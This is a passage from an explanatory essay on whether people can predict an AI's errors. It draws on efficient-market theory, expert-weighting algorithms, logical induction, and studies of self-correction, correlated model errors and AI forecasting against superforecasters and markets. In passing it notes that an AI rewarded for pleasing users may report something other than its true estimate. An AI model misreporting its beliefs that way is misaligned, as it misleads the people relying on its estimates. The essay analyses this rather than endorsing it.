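steps, leaving out constants. The factor that multiplies n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. But the number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the method isn't quick in the sense that defines P.

| Argument | What it depends on | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Maymin on trading rules | No quick method for knapsack | None |
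| Maymin on three-part orders | No quick method for 3-SAT | 3-SAT is easier in theory, but still not quick |
| Hasanhodzic and colleagues on memory | No unproven assumption | None |
| Arora and colleagues on derivatives | No quick way to detect tampering | No quick way has been found |
| Weinberger on orders | PSPACE problems take too long to solve | None |
| Maymin on collusion | No quick way to detect cheating in the actual market | Cases built from 3-SAT are easier in theory, but still not quick |

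The new method doesn't help with knapsack problems because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many letters. It doesn't help with real 3-SAT problems either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it only tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 letters and brackets, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

Experts' failure to find a pattern is weak evidence that an AI would fail too. In October 2026, AI refuted the 3SUM, APSP and exponential time hypotheses. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes a note Gasarch wrote two years earlier about why experts believed them. Apart from personal opinion, the main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. Gasarch also believed that P ≠ NP because a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every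 problem in NP. P versus NP remains unsolved, and Fortnow thinks AI won't settle it without new techniques from people (Fortnow and Gasarch, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026).

### Efficient relative to us

A superhuman agent has limited computing power too, so in any domain with hard enough problems, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict some of its errors. Suppose someone shows an AI a 2,000-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and asks how likely it is that the smaller prime ends in 7. Primes of this size end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the AI says 25 percent. An unlimited reasoner would find the two primes and know whether the right answer was 0 or 100 percent. People can't do this, so they have no way to improve on the AI's answer, and it is efficient relative to them. (Logical induction, a theory of how a program can assign probabilities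 to mathematical claims before it has time to settle them, defines good estimates in a similarly relative way.)

The AI's answer is still efficient relative to people if a quick method for finding the primes exists but no person knows it. This relative efficiency therefore doesn't depend on whether P = NP.

The one exception is the person who chose the two primes and multiplied them. Like the bank that hid its bad mortgages, this person already knows the answer, no matter how much more computing power the AI has.

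People could also learn the answer from someone else. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with an ordinary computer can multiply two proposed primes and check the result. Similarly, a second AI might find a pattern in the first one's errors that no person would have noticed, and people could then test the pattern against new estimates. The first AI would be efficient relative to people working alone, but not relative to people with the second AI's help.

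## Can a single AI be efficient without rivals to correct it?

In Yudkowsky's argument about the Sun, the AI can follow any reasoning a person uses to predict its error, so the argument doesn't require traders or a second AI. A commenter on the Arbital page turns this into a short proof. The proof assumes that an AI never keeps a bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than people at every task, including predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have removed it.

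The proof works only if "better than people" means catching every bias that people catch. An AI that finds 99 of the 100 biases in its estimates is much better at the task than a person who finds five, but the person's five may include the one the AI missed.

### The argument in exact form

A more careful version avoids this gap. Let X be the truth, J be everything the AI knows, and I be everything the observer knows, including the AI's estimate.

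1. Assume that the AI reports the expected value of X given all it knows: estimate = E[ X | J ].
2. Assume that J contains everything in I.

Then

E[ estimate − X | I ] = E[ E[ X | J ] | I ] − E[ X | I ] = 0.

The last step is the one Samuelson used for prices, except that the observer replaces today's traders and the AI replaces tomorrow's better-informed traders.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish in an average year. A warm spring adds 10 tons and a cold one subtracts 10. Plentiful food adds 20 tons and scarce food subtracts 20. Other causes, which nobody can observe, add or subtract 5. Each of the three effects is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The observer knows only that the spring was warm, so he expects 110 tons. The AI also knows about the food, so it reports 130 tons if food was plentiful and 90 if it was scarce.

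The observer disagrees with the AI by 20 tons but can't use the disagreement. The AI is always wrong by 5 tons, but nobody can tell in which direction. When it reports 130 tons, the truth is equally likely to be 125 or 135 tons.

| What the AI does with the temperature | Report if food is plentiful | Report if food is scarce | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it correctly | 130 | 90 | 0 |
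| Doesn't know it | 120 | 80 | −10 |
| Knows it but ignores it | 120 | 80 | −10 |
| Counts it twice | 140 | 100 | +10 |

An AI that ignores the temperature has a typical error of about 11 tons, compared with about 21 for the observer. The observer can still improve the AI's estimate by adding 10 tons. The same correction works if the AI never learned the temperature, in which case the observer has private knowledge.

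The first assumption is about the correct expected value, which may differ from the AI's estimate. An AI that wrongly believes temperature has no effect on fish will sincerely report 120. So the AI must draw the right conclusions from what it knows, as well as being honest and well informed.

### Does an AI correct what it could correct?

An AI can't reach the right conclusion if it can't consider the right hypothesis. Arbital acknowledges that if the truth sometimes lay among ideas that people can consider and the AI can't, people would sometimes predict better. A program that can only fit straight lines will misjudge a curve in a predictable way, however much data it has. This is probably a minor problem for large neural networks, which can represent almost any relationship and have been trained on most of the hypotheses that people have published. But an AI can consider a hypothesis and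 still give it too little weight.

A single AI must also notice when it has made a mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this in 14 language models that answer without reasoning at length first. It planted the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The models recovered from the mistake much less often when it appeared to be their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5 percent. If a model with a blind spot of that size reached the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's mistake, it would do so only about 28 percent of the time after its own.

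Since the mistakes were identical, the models often had the information needed to correct them but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89 percent. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The usual example answers rarely show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models do so constantly.

Planted mistakes aren't typical, however. When Tsui presented real mistakes that models had made as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of their blind spots. But the experiment does show that an AI can fail to work something out even when it is able to. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes other evidence that models correct their own work poorly without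 outside feedback, and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. It proposes having a model check its work in a separate session, where it reads the work as if someone else had written it.

Even an error that somebody has noticed may go uncorrected. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when the company fires a bad chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had recognized for years. The investors couldn't profit from correcting the mistake, so it continued. Something similar could happen inside an AI if a fact held in one part never reaches the part that produces the answer. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that depends on whether a statement comes from the user or from the model. Altering that pattern made the models correct more of their own mistakes.

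Finally, the AI has to report its expected value. Suppose a quantity has a 60 percent chance of being 0 and a 40 percent chance of being 100, so its expected value is 40. If training penalizes the AI by the size of its error, its best report is 0, which has an average penalty of 40, while a report of 40 has an average penalty of 48. Anyone who knows the odds can tell that a report of 0 is too low on average. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best report is 40. An AI that is rewarded for pleasing its users has a more obvious reason to report something other than its expected value.

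### Do different AIs make different mistakes?

In a market, traders can profit by finding other traders' mistakes, so correction doesn't depend on people noticing their own. The trader who finds a mistake may not share the belief that caused it. A single AI checks an answer with the same knowledge and habits of thought that it used to produce the answer. If someone asks it the same question ten times and averages the answers, random errors will partly cancel, but a false belief will affect all ten.

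The ten analysts in the earlier example reduced their typical error from $10 to $3.16 by averaging, but only because their errors were independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of n estimates is

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ten analysts and a correlation of 0.6, this is $8. A million analysts would reduce it only to $7.75.

Different AIs could check each other, but they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate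 models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both missed, although no public information connects the two.

Newer studies report similar results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to hard science questions with high confidence, though it compared them on only 46 questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

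The Colombian study also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and concludes that the group as a whole "knows" the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. The vote may have lost to the best model partly because the other 14 were less accurate, not only because they made the same mistakes.

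Some of the agreement may have causes that aren't specific to AI. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who miss a question would also tend to choose the same one. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two models that give the right answer to a mismarked question will seem to share an error. This matters most for the best models, which make few real errors. Still, the correlations are large enough that agreement between AIs is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that differences in how models seem to generate their answers help predict which ones fail together. If so, developers could choose checkers less likely to share a model's mistakes.

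Traders can share blind spots too, as quantitative funds did in August 2007. Even then, an outsider who sees a mistake can move the market price by trading, but has no comparable way to change an AI's answer.

### Slow tests and fast planners

Trading may not be the only way to correct errors. The essayist Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that markets are one example of a more general pattern in which a slow but accurate test corrects the errors of a fast but fallible planner.

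In most companies, managers make plans and give orders instead of running an internal market, and they judge the results by internal measures such as the number of daily users. These measures give quick and detailed feedback, but they can be misleading. Bankruptcy is a much better test of whether a company is doing something worthwhile, but a company can misjudge itself for years before going bankrupt, and the bankruptcy doesn't show which of a million decisions was to blame.

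DeepMind researchers used this arrangement to train 30 programs to play capture the flag, a team video game. During each match, the programs learned from the points they gave themselves for events such as capturing a flag. After each set of matches, a second process replaced the less successful programs with altered copies of the more successful ones and changed how many points each event was worth. A program that collected points but lost its matches would therefore be replaced.

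Gwern adds that selection improves companies very little, because a successful company can't make an exact copy of itself. Developers can copy an AI exactly, so such tests should improve AI much more than bankruptcy improves companies. On this view, an AI doesn't need rival traders if something compares its answers with real results and changes the AI when its answers are wrong.

### Experts inside one program

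The competition can also take place within a single program. Computer scientists have worked out how a program should combine the forecasts of many "experts," which can be people, formulas or smaller programs. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes a method in which every expert starts with a weight of 1, and each time an expert is wrong, the program multiplies that expert's weight by 1 − ε.

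Suppose ε is one half. Expert A forecasts rain every day, B and C forecast dry weather, and it always rains. The program gives rain a probability equal to A's share of the total weight.

| Day | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Program's probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 80% |

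The program's loss each day is the probability it gave to the wrong outcome. It loses 1.7 points over these four days, and its total loss would stay below 2 however long this continued. Money moved from Ben to Ann in much the same way after Ann's forecast came true.

The program could instead always side with the heavier group, but then it might make twice as many mistakes as the best expert. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes that no method without randomness can guarantee anything better. Suppose one expert always predicts rain, another always predicts dry weather, and an opponent who knows the program's rule picks the weather so that the program is wrong every day. One of the two experts will still be wrong at most half the time.

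A program's *regret* is its total loss minus the best expert's. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that the standard weighting method, with k experts and T forecasts, has a worst-case regret of

√(T × ln k / 2).

With 100 experts and 10,000 forecasts, the regret comes to about 152 points, or 1.5 per hundred forecasts. With a million experts, it is only 263. According to *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), no method can improve on this growth rate by more than a constant factor when an opponent chooses the outcomes.

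The program therefore does nearly as well as its best expert in the long run, without being told in advance which one that is. An observer whose own method is on the list can't do much better overall. But if all the experts share a false belief, the program's predictions will reflect it. Another observer may also notice that A is reliable in winter and B in summer, and do better than either expert by switching between them. The program is guaranteed to nearly match that observer in the long run only if "follow A in winter and B in summer" is on the list as an expert.

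### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the probability as the share's price. The program contains experts that look for errors in its forecasts instead of making their own, while a slow theorem prover settles more statements every day.

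The experts are small trading programs that can see all the prices. One of them might buy both a statement and its opposite whenever the two together cost less than $1. It would make money without understanding the statement.

A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses don't. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a few dollars until the proof arrives and then gains 50 cents every day. A *logical inductor* is a program whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

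Garrabrant and colleagues' program sets its prices for day n as follows:

1. It lists efficiently computable traders in an order that eventually includes all of them, and lets the first n trade.
2. It makes many versions of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any trade that could lose more than the version's budget, given what the prover has settled so far.
3. It combines all the versions into one big trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2^(k+b). These weights shrink so quickly that all the versions together can never lose more than $2.
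4. It searches for prices at which the big trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices always exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many shares at once.

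The big trader's total gain is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Suppose trader number 3 never risks more than $2, and that version of it has a weight of 1/32. Since the big trader gains less than $1 and the other versions lose at most $2, trader 3 can have added at most $3 to the total, so its own gain is at most 32 × $3 = $96. The same argument limits the gains of every trader with limited losses, so none of them can exploit the prices.

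But the limits can be enormous. For trader number 100 with a budget of $10, the limit is 3 × 2^110, or about 4 × 10^33 dollars. The proof would allow this trader to make a dollar a day from the same predictable error for about 10^31 years. The prices may well improve much faster than that, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a date by which its price will be close to $1. Anyone with such a program could use it to determine which statements have proofs, which no program can do in general.

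In the limit, the prices come close to satisfying the definition of epistemic efficiency. Take any list of statements that a fast program can write out, and any fast rule for selecting some of them, such as those priced between 60 and 70 cents. If a fast program can find out whether each selected statement was true before the next one comes up, the average of price minus truth value approaches zero, so an observer limited to fast methods can't find a lasting bias. Without such feedback, the average bias is only guaranteed to keep returning to nearly zero, and may not stay there.

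The program also learns to set each price equal to the price it expects later, as in Samuelson's model. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the same researchers list twelve properties of good reasoning about mathematics. They designed the program for only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow.

The program is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical work. But it shows that a single program with no outside rivals can become efficient relative to every fast method, given unlimited time. The program still depends on the theorem prover, because without proofs the traders would have much less evidence about which prices are wrong.

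### What training removes and what it leaves

Ordinary training corrects a large AI model's errors much as a market would, although developers don't simulate a market to do it. The model makes a prediction, a formula scores it, and training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved the score. If the model's errors are predictable, some adjustment would usually reduce them, and training tends to find it. Gwern compares these adjustments to traders' profits and losses, which shift influence toward the traders who have been right.

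Training removes large and frequent biases most easily. If the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias, which is the average error. Suppose random errors have a typical size of 10, which gives a variance of 100. A bias of 3 raises the average penalty to 109, so removing it improves the score noticeably. A bias of 0.1 raises it only to 100.01, a difference that randomness in training can easily hide. Small biases can therefore survive, much as the small pattern in Fama's Dow Jones data survived because of trading costs.

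A larger bias can persist if it is rare. A bias of 10 that affects one question in a million adds 0.0001 to the average penalty. Markets handle such cases better, because a specialist can make a living by correcting the price of one obscure company, even if that company barely matters to the market as a whole.

Training has no direct effect on errors that don't affect the score. If the people grading an AI's answers all share a false belief, the AI gets better grades by repeating it. Using another AI as the grader doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The blind spot Tsui measured probably survived for a similar reason. Training rewarded the models for imitating examples that hardly ever contained corrections.

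Nobody can score an AI's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, because nobody will ever count them. Training can only use problems with known answers to teach an AI to do physics and check its work, and the AI then has to apply those skills to the Sun. An AI with those skills is very unlikely to forget that hydrogen is light. But it could still have a false belief about the Sun's interior that never affected its score in training, and an astronomer who knew the belief was false could predict whether the AI's estimate was too high or too low.

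## What can people know that an AI's estimates leave out?

An astronomer who knows that an AI is wrong about the Sun's interior is much like a director who knows that her company is about to merge. Under the strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect even what the director knows. Economists have tested this by checking how well company insiders do when they trade.

### What company insiders earn

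American directors and executives may trade their own company's shares if they report the trades and don't act on important unpublished news. In 1974 Jeffrey Jaffe compared these reports with later share prices and found that insiders beat the market. Outsiders who copied the trades seemed to profit too, for up to eight months after the reports became public. Profits from public reports would contradict the semi-strong form as well.

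Nejat Seyhun (1986) repeated the test with about 60,000 trades from 1975 to 1981. Insiders again made money, but people who copied them did not. Insiders tended to buy shares in small companies and sell shares in large ones, so the apparent profit from copying them was probably just the high return on small companies, which Jaffe's model of risk didn't explain. In his 1991 review, Fama accepted this explanation and agreed that insiders know things that prices don't reflect.

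Leslie Jeng, Andrew Metrick and Richard Zeckhauser (2003) treated all the shares insiders bought as one fund that held each share for six months. The fund beat comparable investments by more than 6 percent a year. The shares insiders sold did not do significantly worse than expected, probably because people often sell to buy a house or spread their risks. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski (2012) separated out insiders who traded in the same month year after year. These insiders' routine trades earned almost nothing extra, while other insiders' trades earned about 0.8 percent a month more than expected.

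Private information can also be a conclusion someone has drawn from public facts. The Value Line Investment Survey ranked 1,700 shares every week, from 1 (best) to 5. Fama reports that shares moving up from 2 to 1 gained about 2.4 percent within three days, and those of the smallest companies gained 5.2 percent. Value Line's analysts had apparently worked out something that prices did not reflect until they published it. But their advantage was hard to use. From 1984 to mid-1990, the top-ranked shares earned 16.9 percent a year on paper, compared with 15.2 percent for a broad index, but Value Line's own fund for these shares earned only 12.7 percent.

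### The three forms applied to an AI

Someone trying to predict an AI's errors may know only its past estimates and how they turned out, which corresponds to the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis. They may also know everything public (the semi-strong form), or have private information as well (the strong form).

Language models have failed even the weak-form test. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that language models hedge by giving probabilities too close to 50 percent. When the right probability is 85 percent, a model may give 60 percent. Anyone with a record of the model's past forecasts could therefore improve its next one by moving it further from 50 percent.

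Forecasters measure such improvements with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the forecasting website Metaculus corrected AI forecasts from two of its tournaments in this way, which lowered their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Alur and colleagues' system makes the correction automatically as its last step. Everyone in a market can see past prices, but an AI may never receive the outcomes of its earlier forecasts unless somebody provides them.

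To pass the semi-strong test, an AI has to find the relevant public facts as well as reason about them. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 questions whose answers nobody knew yet. It scored 0.100 when it could search the news and 0.361 when it couldn't, where lower is better. The second score is worse than it would have got by always answering 50 percent. Without the search, practically anyone who read the news could have corrected its estimates.

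An AI can pass the other two tests and still fail the strong one. Suppose that out of every 100 concerts, a singer loses her voice on the morning of 5 and cancels 4 of those. She also cancels 1 of the other 95, for a total of 5 cancellations. The AI has studied every public record and reasons perfectly, but only the singer knows how her voice is today.

| Singer's voice | Share of concerts | AI's probability that she sings | Correct probability | AI's average error |
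|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 5% | 95% | 20% | +75 points |
| Fine | 95% | 95% | 98.9% | −3.9 points |
| All mornings | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The AI's errors average zero, so its record looks perfect, but the singer knows every morning whether its estimate is too high or too low. A more intelligent AI would also say 95 percent unless it found evidence about her voice. The argument that an AI can correct itself doesn't apply, because that argument depends on the AI knowing everything the observer knows.

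### What people keep to themselves

Much private knowledge is local. The shipper in Hayek's example knew which steamers were about to sail half empty, but tracking signals, satellite photographs and online bookings now record a lot of this. As AI systems get access to more sensors and records, people will probably lose this advantage faster than other kinds of private knowledge, because nobody is trying to protect it. They will still know some things that nobody thought worth writing down, such as that a bridge shakes more than it did last winter.

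Secrets should stay out of an AI's estimates for longer than other kinds of knowledge. A director can keep a planned merger out of the company's files, and more surveillance may only make her more careful. An AI could still guess a lot about the merger from side effects, such as lawyers flying back and forth between two head offices. But a password that someone chose by rolling dice leaves no such clues.

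People also have private access to their experiences and intentions. An AI mostly has to ask someone how bad their headache feels. Knowing one's own intentions is less of an advantage than it seems, because people often don't do what they intend. If a student sincerely plans to finish a thesis by June but has missed four earlier deadlines, an AI that knows about those deadlines may predict the finish date better than the student.

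People who hear a forecast about themselves can decide to prove it wrong. If an AI announces a 90 percent chance that Tom will order tea, Tom can order coffee. If he always does whatever the AI calls less likely, every announced probability except 50 percent will be wrong in a direction that Tom can predict, however well the AI understands him. The AI can avoid this only by saying 50 percent or by not telling Tom its forecast.

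Most other private knowledge stops being an advantage once the person shares it. If the singer tells the AI that she has lost her voice, the AI lowers its estimate from 95 to 20 percent, and she can no longer predict its error.

This works only if the AI believes her. If half of all such messages are pranks by fans, the AI should estimate about 59 percent, which the singer will still know is too high. In a market, the analyst who visited the factory could move the price by risking her own money, without convincing anyone. The singer has no similar option, so the AI needs other evidence that she is honest, such as whether her earlier messages were true. People also leave out facts they don't realize are relevant, though an AI that asks good questions could discover some of these.

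### Does a human forecast improve the AI's?

To find out whether people know something that an AI's estimates leave out, researchers can mix human forecasts with the AI's and see whether the mixture is more accurate. Let a be the AI's forecast, h the human one and X the outcome. A mixture that gives the human forecast a weight of w is a + w(h − a). If the AI is epistemically efficient relative to the people, its error a − X averages zero whatever a and h are, and the average squared error of the mixture is

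average of (a − X)² + w² × average of (h − a)².

The second term is never negative, so adding human forecasts to an efficient AI's estimates cannot make them more accurate. If giving the human forecasts some weight reliably improves accuracy, the AI is not efficient relative to these people. Researchers have to check this on new questions, because some weight will nearly always improve accuracy on old ones by chance.

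People can be less accurate than the AI and still improve its forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can improve a combined forecast more than a stronger but redundant one.

An improvement from adding human forecasts doesn't prove that people have private knowledge. If the AI's estimates are too close to 50 percent, bolder human forecasts will help just by pulling the combined estimate away from it. The AI's answers also vary between attempts, and averaging ten attempts improved the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' system from 0.118 to 0.114 without any human help. A fair test should correct the AI's hedging and average several attempts before adding the human forecasts. If the forecasts still help, people either know a fact that the AI lacks or understand something better than it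 does.

If people don't help, the test shows only that these people had little to add on these questions. Someone with a private fact about one question in a thousand would hardly change the average score, even if the AI were badly wrong on that question.

When w = 1 in the formula, the mixture is just the human forecast, so people's average squared error should exceed an efficient AI's by the average of (h − a)². If the two forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the AI's error should be lower by 0.01. If the errors are equal instead, the AI is not efficient relative to the people, and a simple average of the two forecasts will have an error 0.0025 lower than either.

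### AI against superforecasters and markets

*Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41 percent of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On the institute's other questions, which concern data such as economic statistics, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters in an early count.

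The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. *The copier line* adds that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions but counts as much as their score on 521 data questions. An AI can also do well on the market questions by copying a price that people have already worked out. Alur and colleagues note that the best AI in the 2024 study that introduced ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.109 on these questions, and would have improved it to 0.096 by repeating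 the price it was given.

Alur and colleagues ran the combination test itself, using market prices as the human forecasts. The table shows Brier scores.

| Questions | AI alone | Market price alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

On the heavily traded markets, the best mixture gave the price about two thirds of the weight and beat both forecasts, so neither the AI nor the traders were efficient relative to the other. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) likewise found that mixing an AI's forecasts with market prices helped predict which words executives would use when presenting their company's results.

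Alur and colleagues conclude from the first row that the price added nothing on ForecastBench. But the AI in that row had probably seen the price already, in which case adding it again could hardly help. Elsewhere they report that their system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. This improvement suggests that traders knew something useful here too.

Market prices also increasingly reflect trades made by AIs. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. People are more likely to share successes like this than failures, but AI traders clearly influence some of these prices.

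### Metaculus's tournaments

Alur and colleagues used mostly old questions, and they estimate that 1.65 percent of their search results revealed something about the outcome. Metaculus avoids this problem in its tournaments by asking about events that haven't happened yet. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros," with a team of the ten best AI programs, or "bots," which it picks by their results on other questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The bot team's score on a question is

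100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened),

so a negative average means that the Pros did better. The last column of the table translates each score into the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome if the Pros gave it 80 percent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the Pros said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
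| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

In the newest result, from December 1, the Pros' lead over the bots has almost vanished and could easily be luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the bot team didn't help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

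The results are too imprecise for a near tie to show that the bots are not efficient relative to the Pros. On questions with roughly even odds, an efficient bot team that typically disagreed with the Pros by 10 percentage points would lead by about 2 points. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, which just includes such a lead. Averaging the two teams' forecasts on the same questions would be a more direct test. Even then, the Pros' forecasts might not be purely human. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models too.

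In the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete with the public, a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, during the summer contest, a bot was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. He is less sure about conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

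### When everyone has the same information

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AI models with people who had no private knowledge. The models, 346 managers and three trained investors were given the same descriptions of 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter and asked to predict which would raise the most. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for the best model and 0.45 for the best person. Combining the two gave only 0.67.

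That alone doesn't show the person had nothing to add, because a combination can give a weaker forecaster too much weight. But if the combination was roughly an average of the two rankings, the three correlations imply that even the best weighting would have raised the model's correlation by less than 0.01. So when everyone had the same information, the best person's judgment added almost nothing to the AI's, although 30 projects is a small sample.

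Metaculus's Pros can use whatever they know, but most of it is probably public, so their results mainly concern the semi-strong form. One question in the spring tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Some of Tesla's managers could probably have beaten both teams by looking at an internal report, and the bots could have matched the managers if someone had shown them the same report.

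## How can an observer tell an AI's error from an unknown goal?

Tesla delivers a definite number of cars each quarter, so anyone can score a forecast of that number. Actions are harder to score, because an action is a mistake only if another one would have served the agent's goals better. If an AI does something that looks foolish, it may have made a mistake, or it may have a goal that the observer doesn't know about. (The action may also be better than it looks, like many of a chess program's odd moves.)

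An observer cannot call an AI's choice a mistake without assuming something about what the AI wants. Suppose an AI turns down an even chance of winning $100 and takes a certain $45 instead. It may care only about the expected amount of money and wrongly believe that the chance of winning is 40 percent, or it may know the odds and dislike risk. This resembles the joint hypothesis problem in finance, where a surprising return may mean that either the price or the economist's model of risk was wrong.

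Arbital's chess example of instrumental efficiency works because everyone knows the program is trying to win. When the program gives up its queen, spectators look for the hidden attack. But if a parent has set the program to lose narrowly to a child, it may be giving up its queen in order to lose.

### One set of choices, three explanations

Suppose an AI drives a delivery van between two towns. The highway takes 30 minutes, and the coast road takes 40 but has a fine view on sunny days. The AI takes the coast road whenever it is sunny and the highway whenever it is cloudy. The table shows three possible goals, as scores for each route, and for each goal a way of choosing that produces exactly this behavior.

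| Goal | Sunny: coast / highway | Cloudy: coast / highway | How the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view if there is one, otherwise speed | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Always the highest score |
| Speed only | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | The highest score when cloudy, the lowest when sunny |
| The opposite of the first goal | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Always the lowest score |

Suppose an AI takes a scenic road on sunny days and the faster highway on other days. If it wants the view, it is competent, and nobody can name a better choice for it. If it wants only speed, it makes a mistake every sunny day, perhaps because it wrongly believes that the highway is jammed then. If its goal is the opposite of the first, it chooses wrongly every day. Longer observation can't distinguish these explanations, because all three always predict the same choices. But they have different implications for whether the AI is efficient and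 how to help it. For example, it needs a traffic report if it wants only speed, but no help if it wants the view.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behavior can be explained by any goal if nothing is assumed about the agent's biases. An agent's *policy* is what it would do in every situation. A *planner* is anything that turns a goal into a policy, including all of the agent's biases. For any policy and any goal, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce the same policy every time. The observer knows the whole policy, and so can predict everything the agent will do without knowing what it wants.

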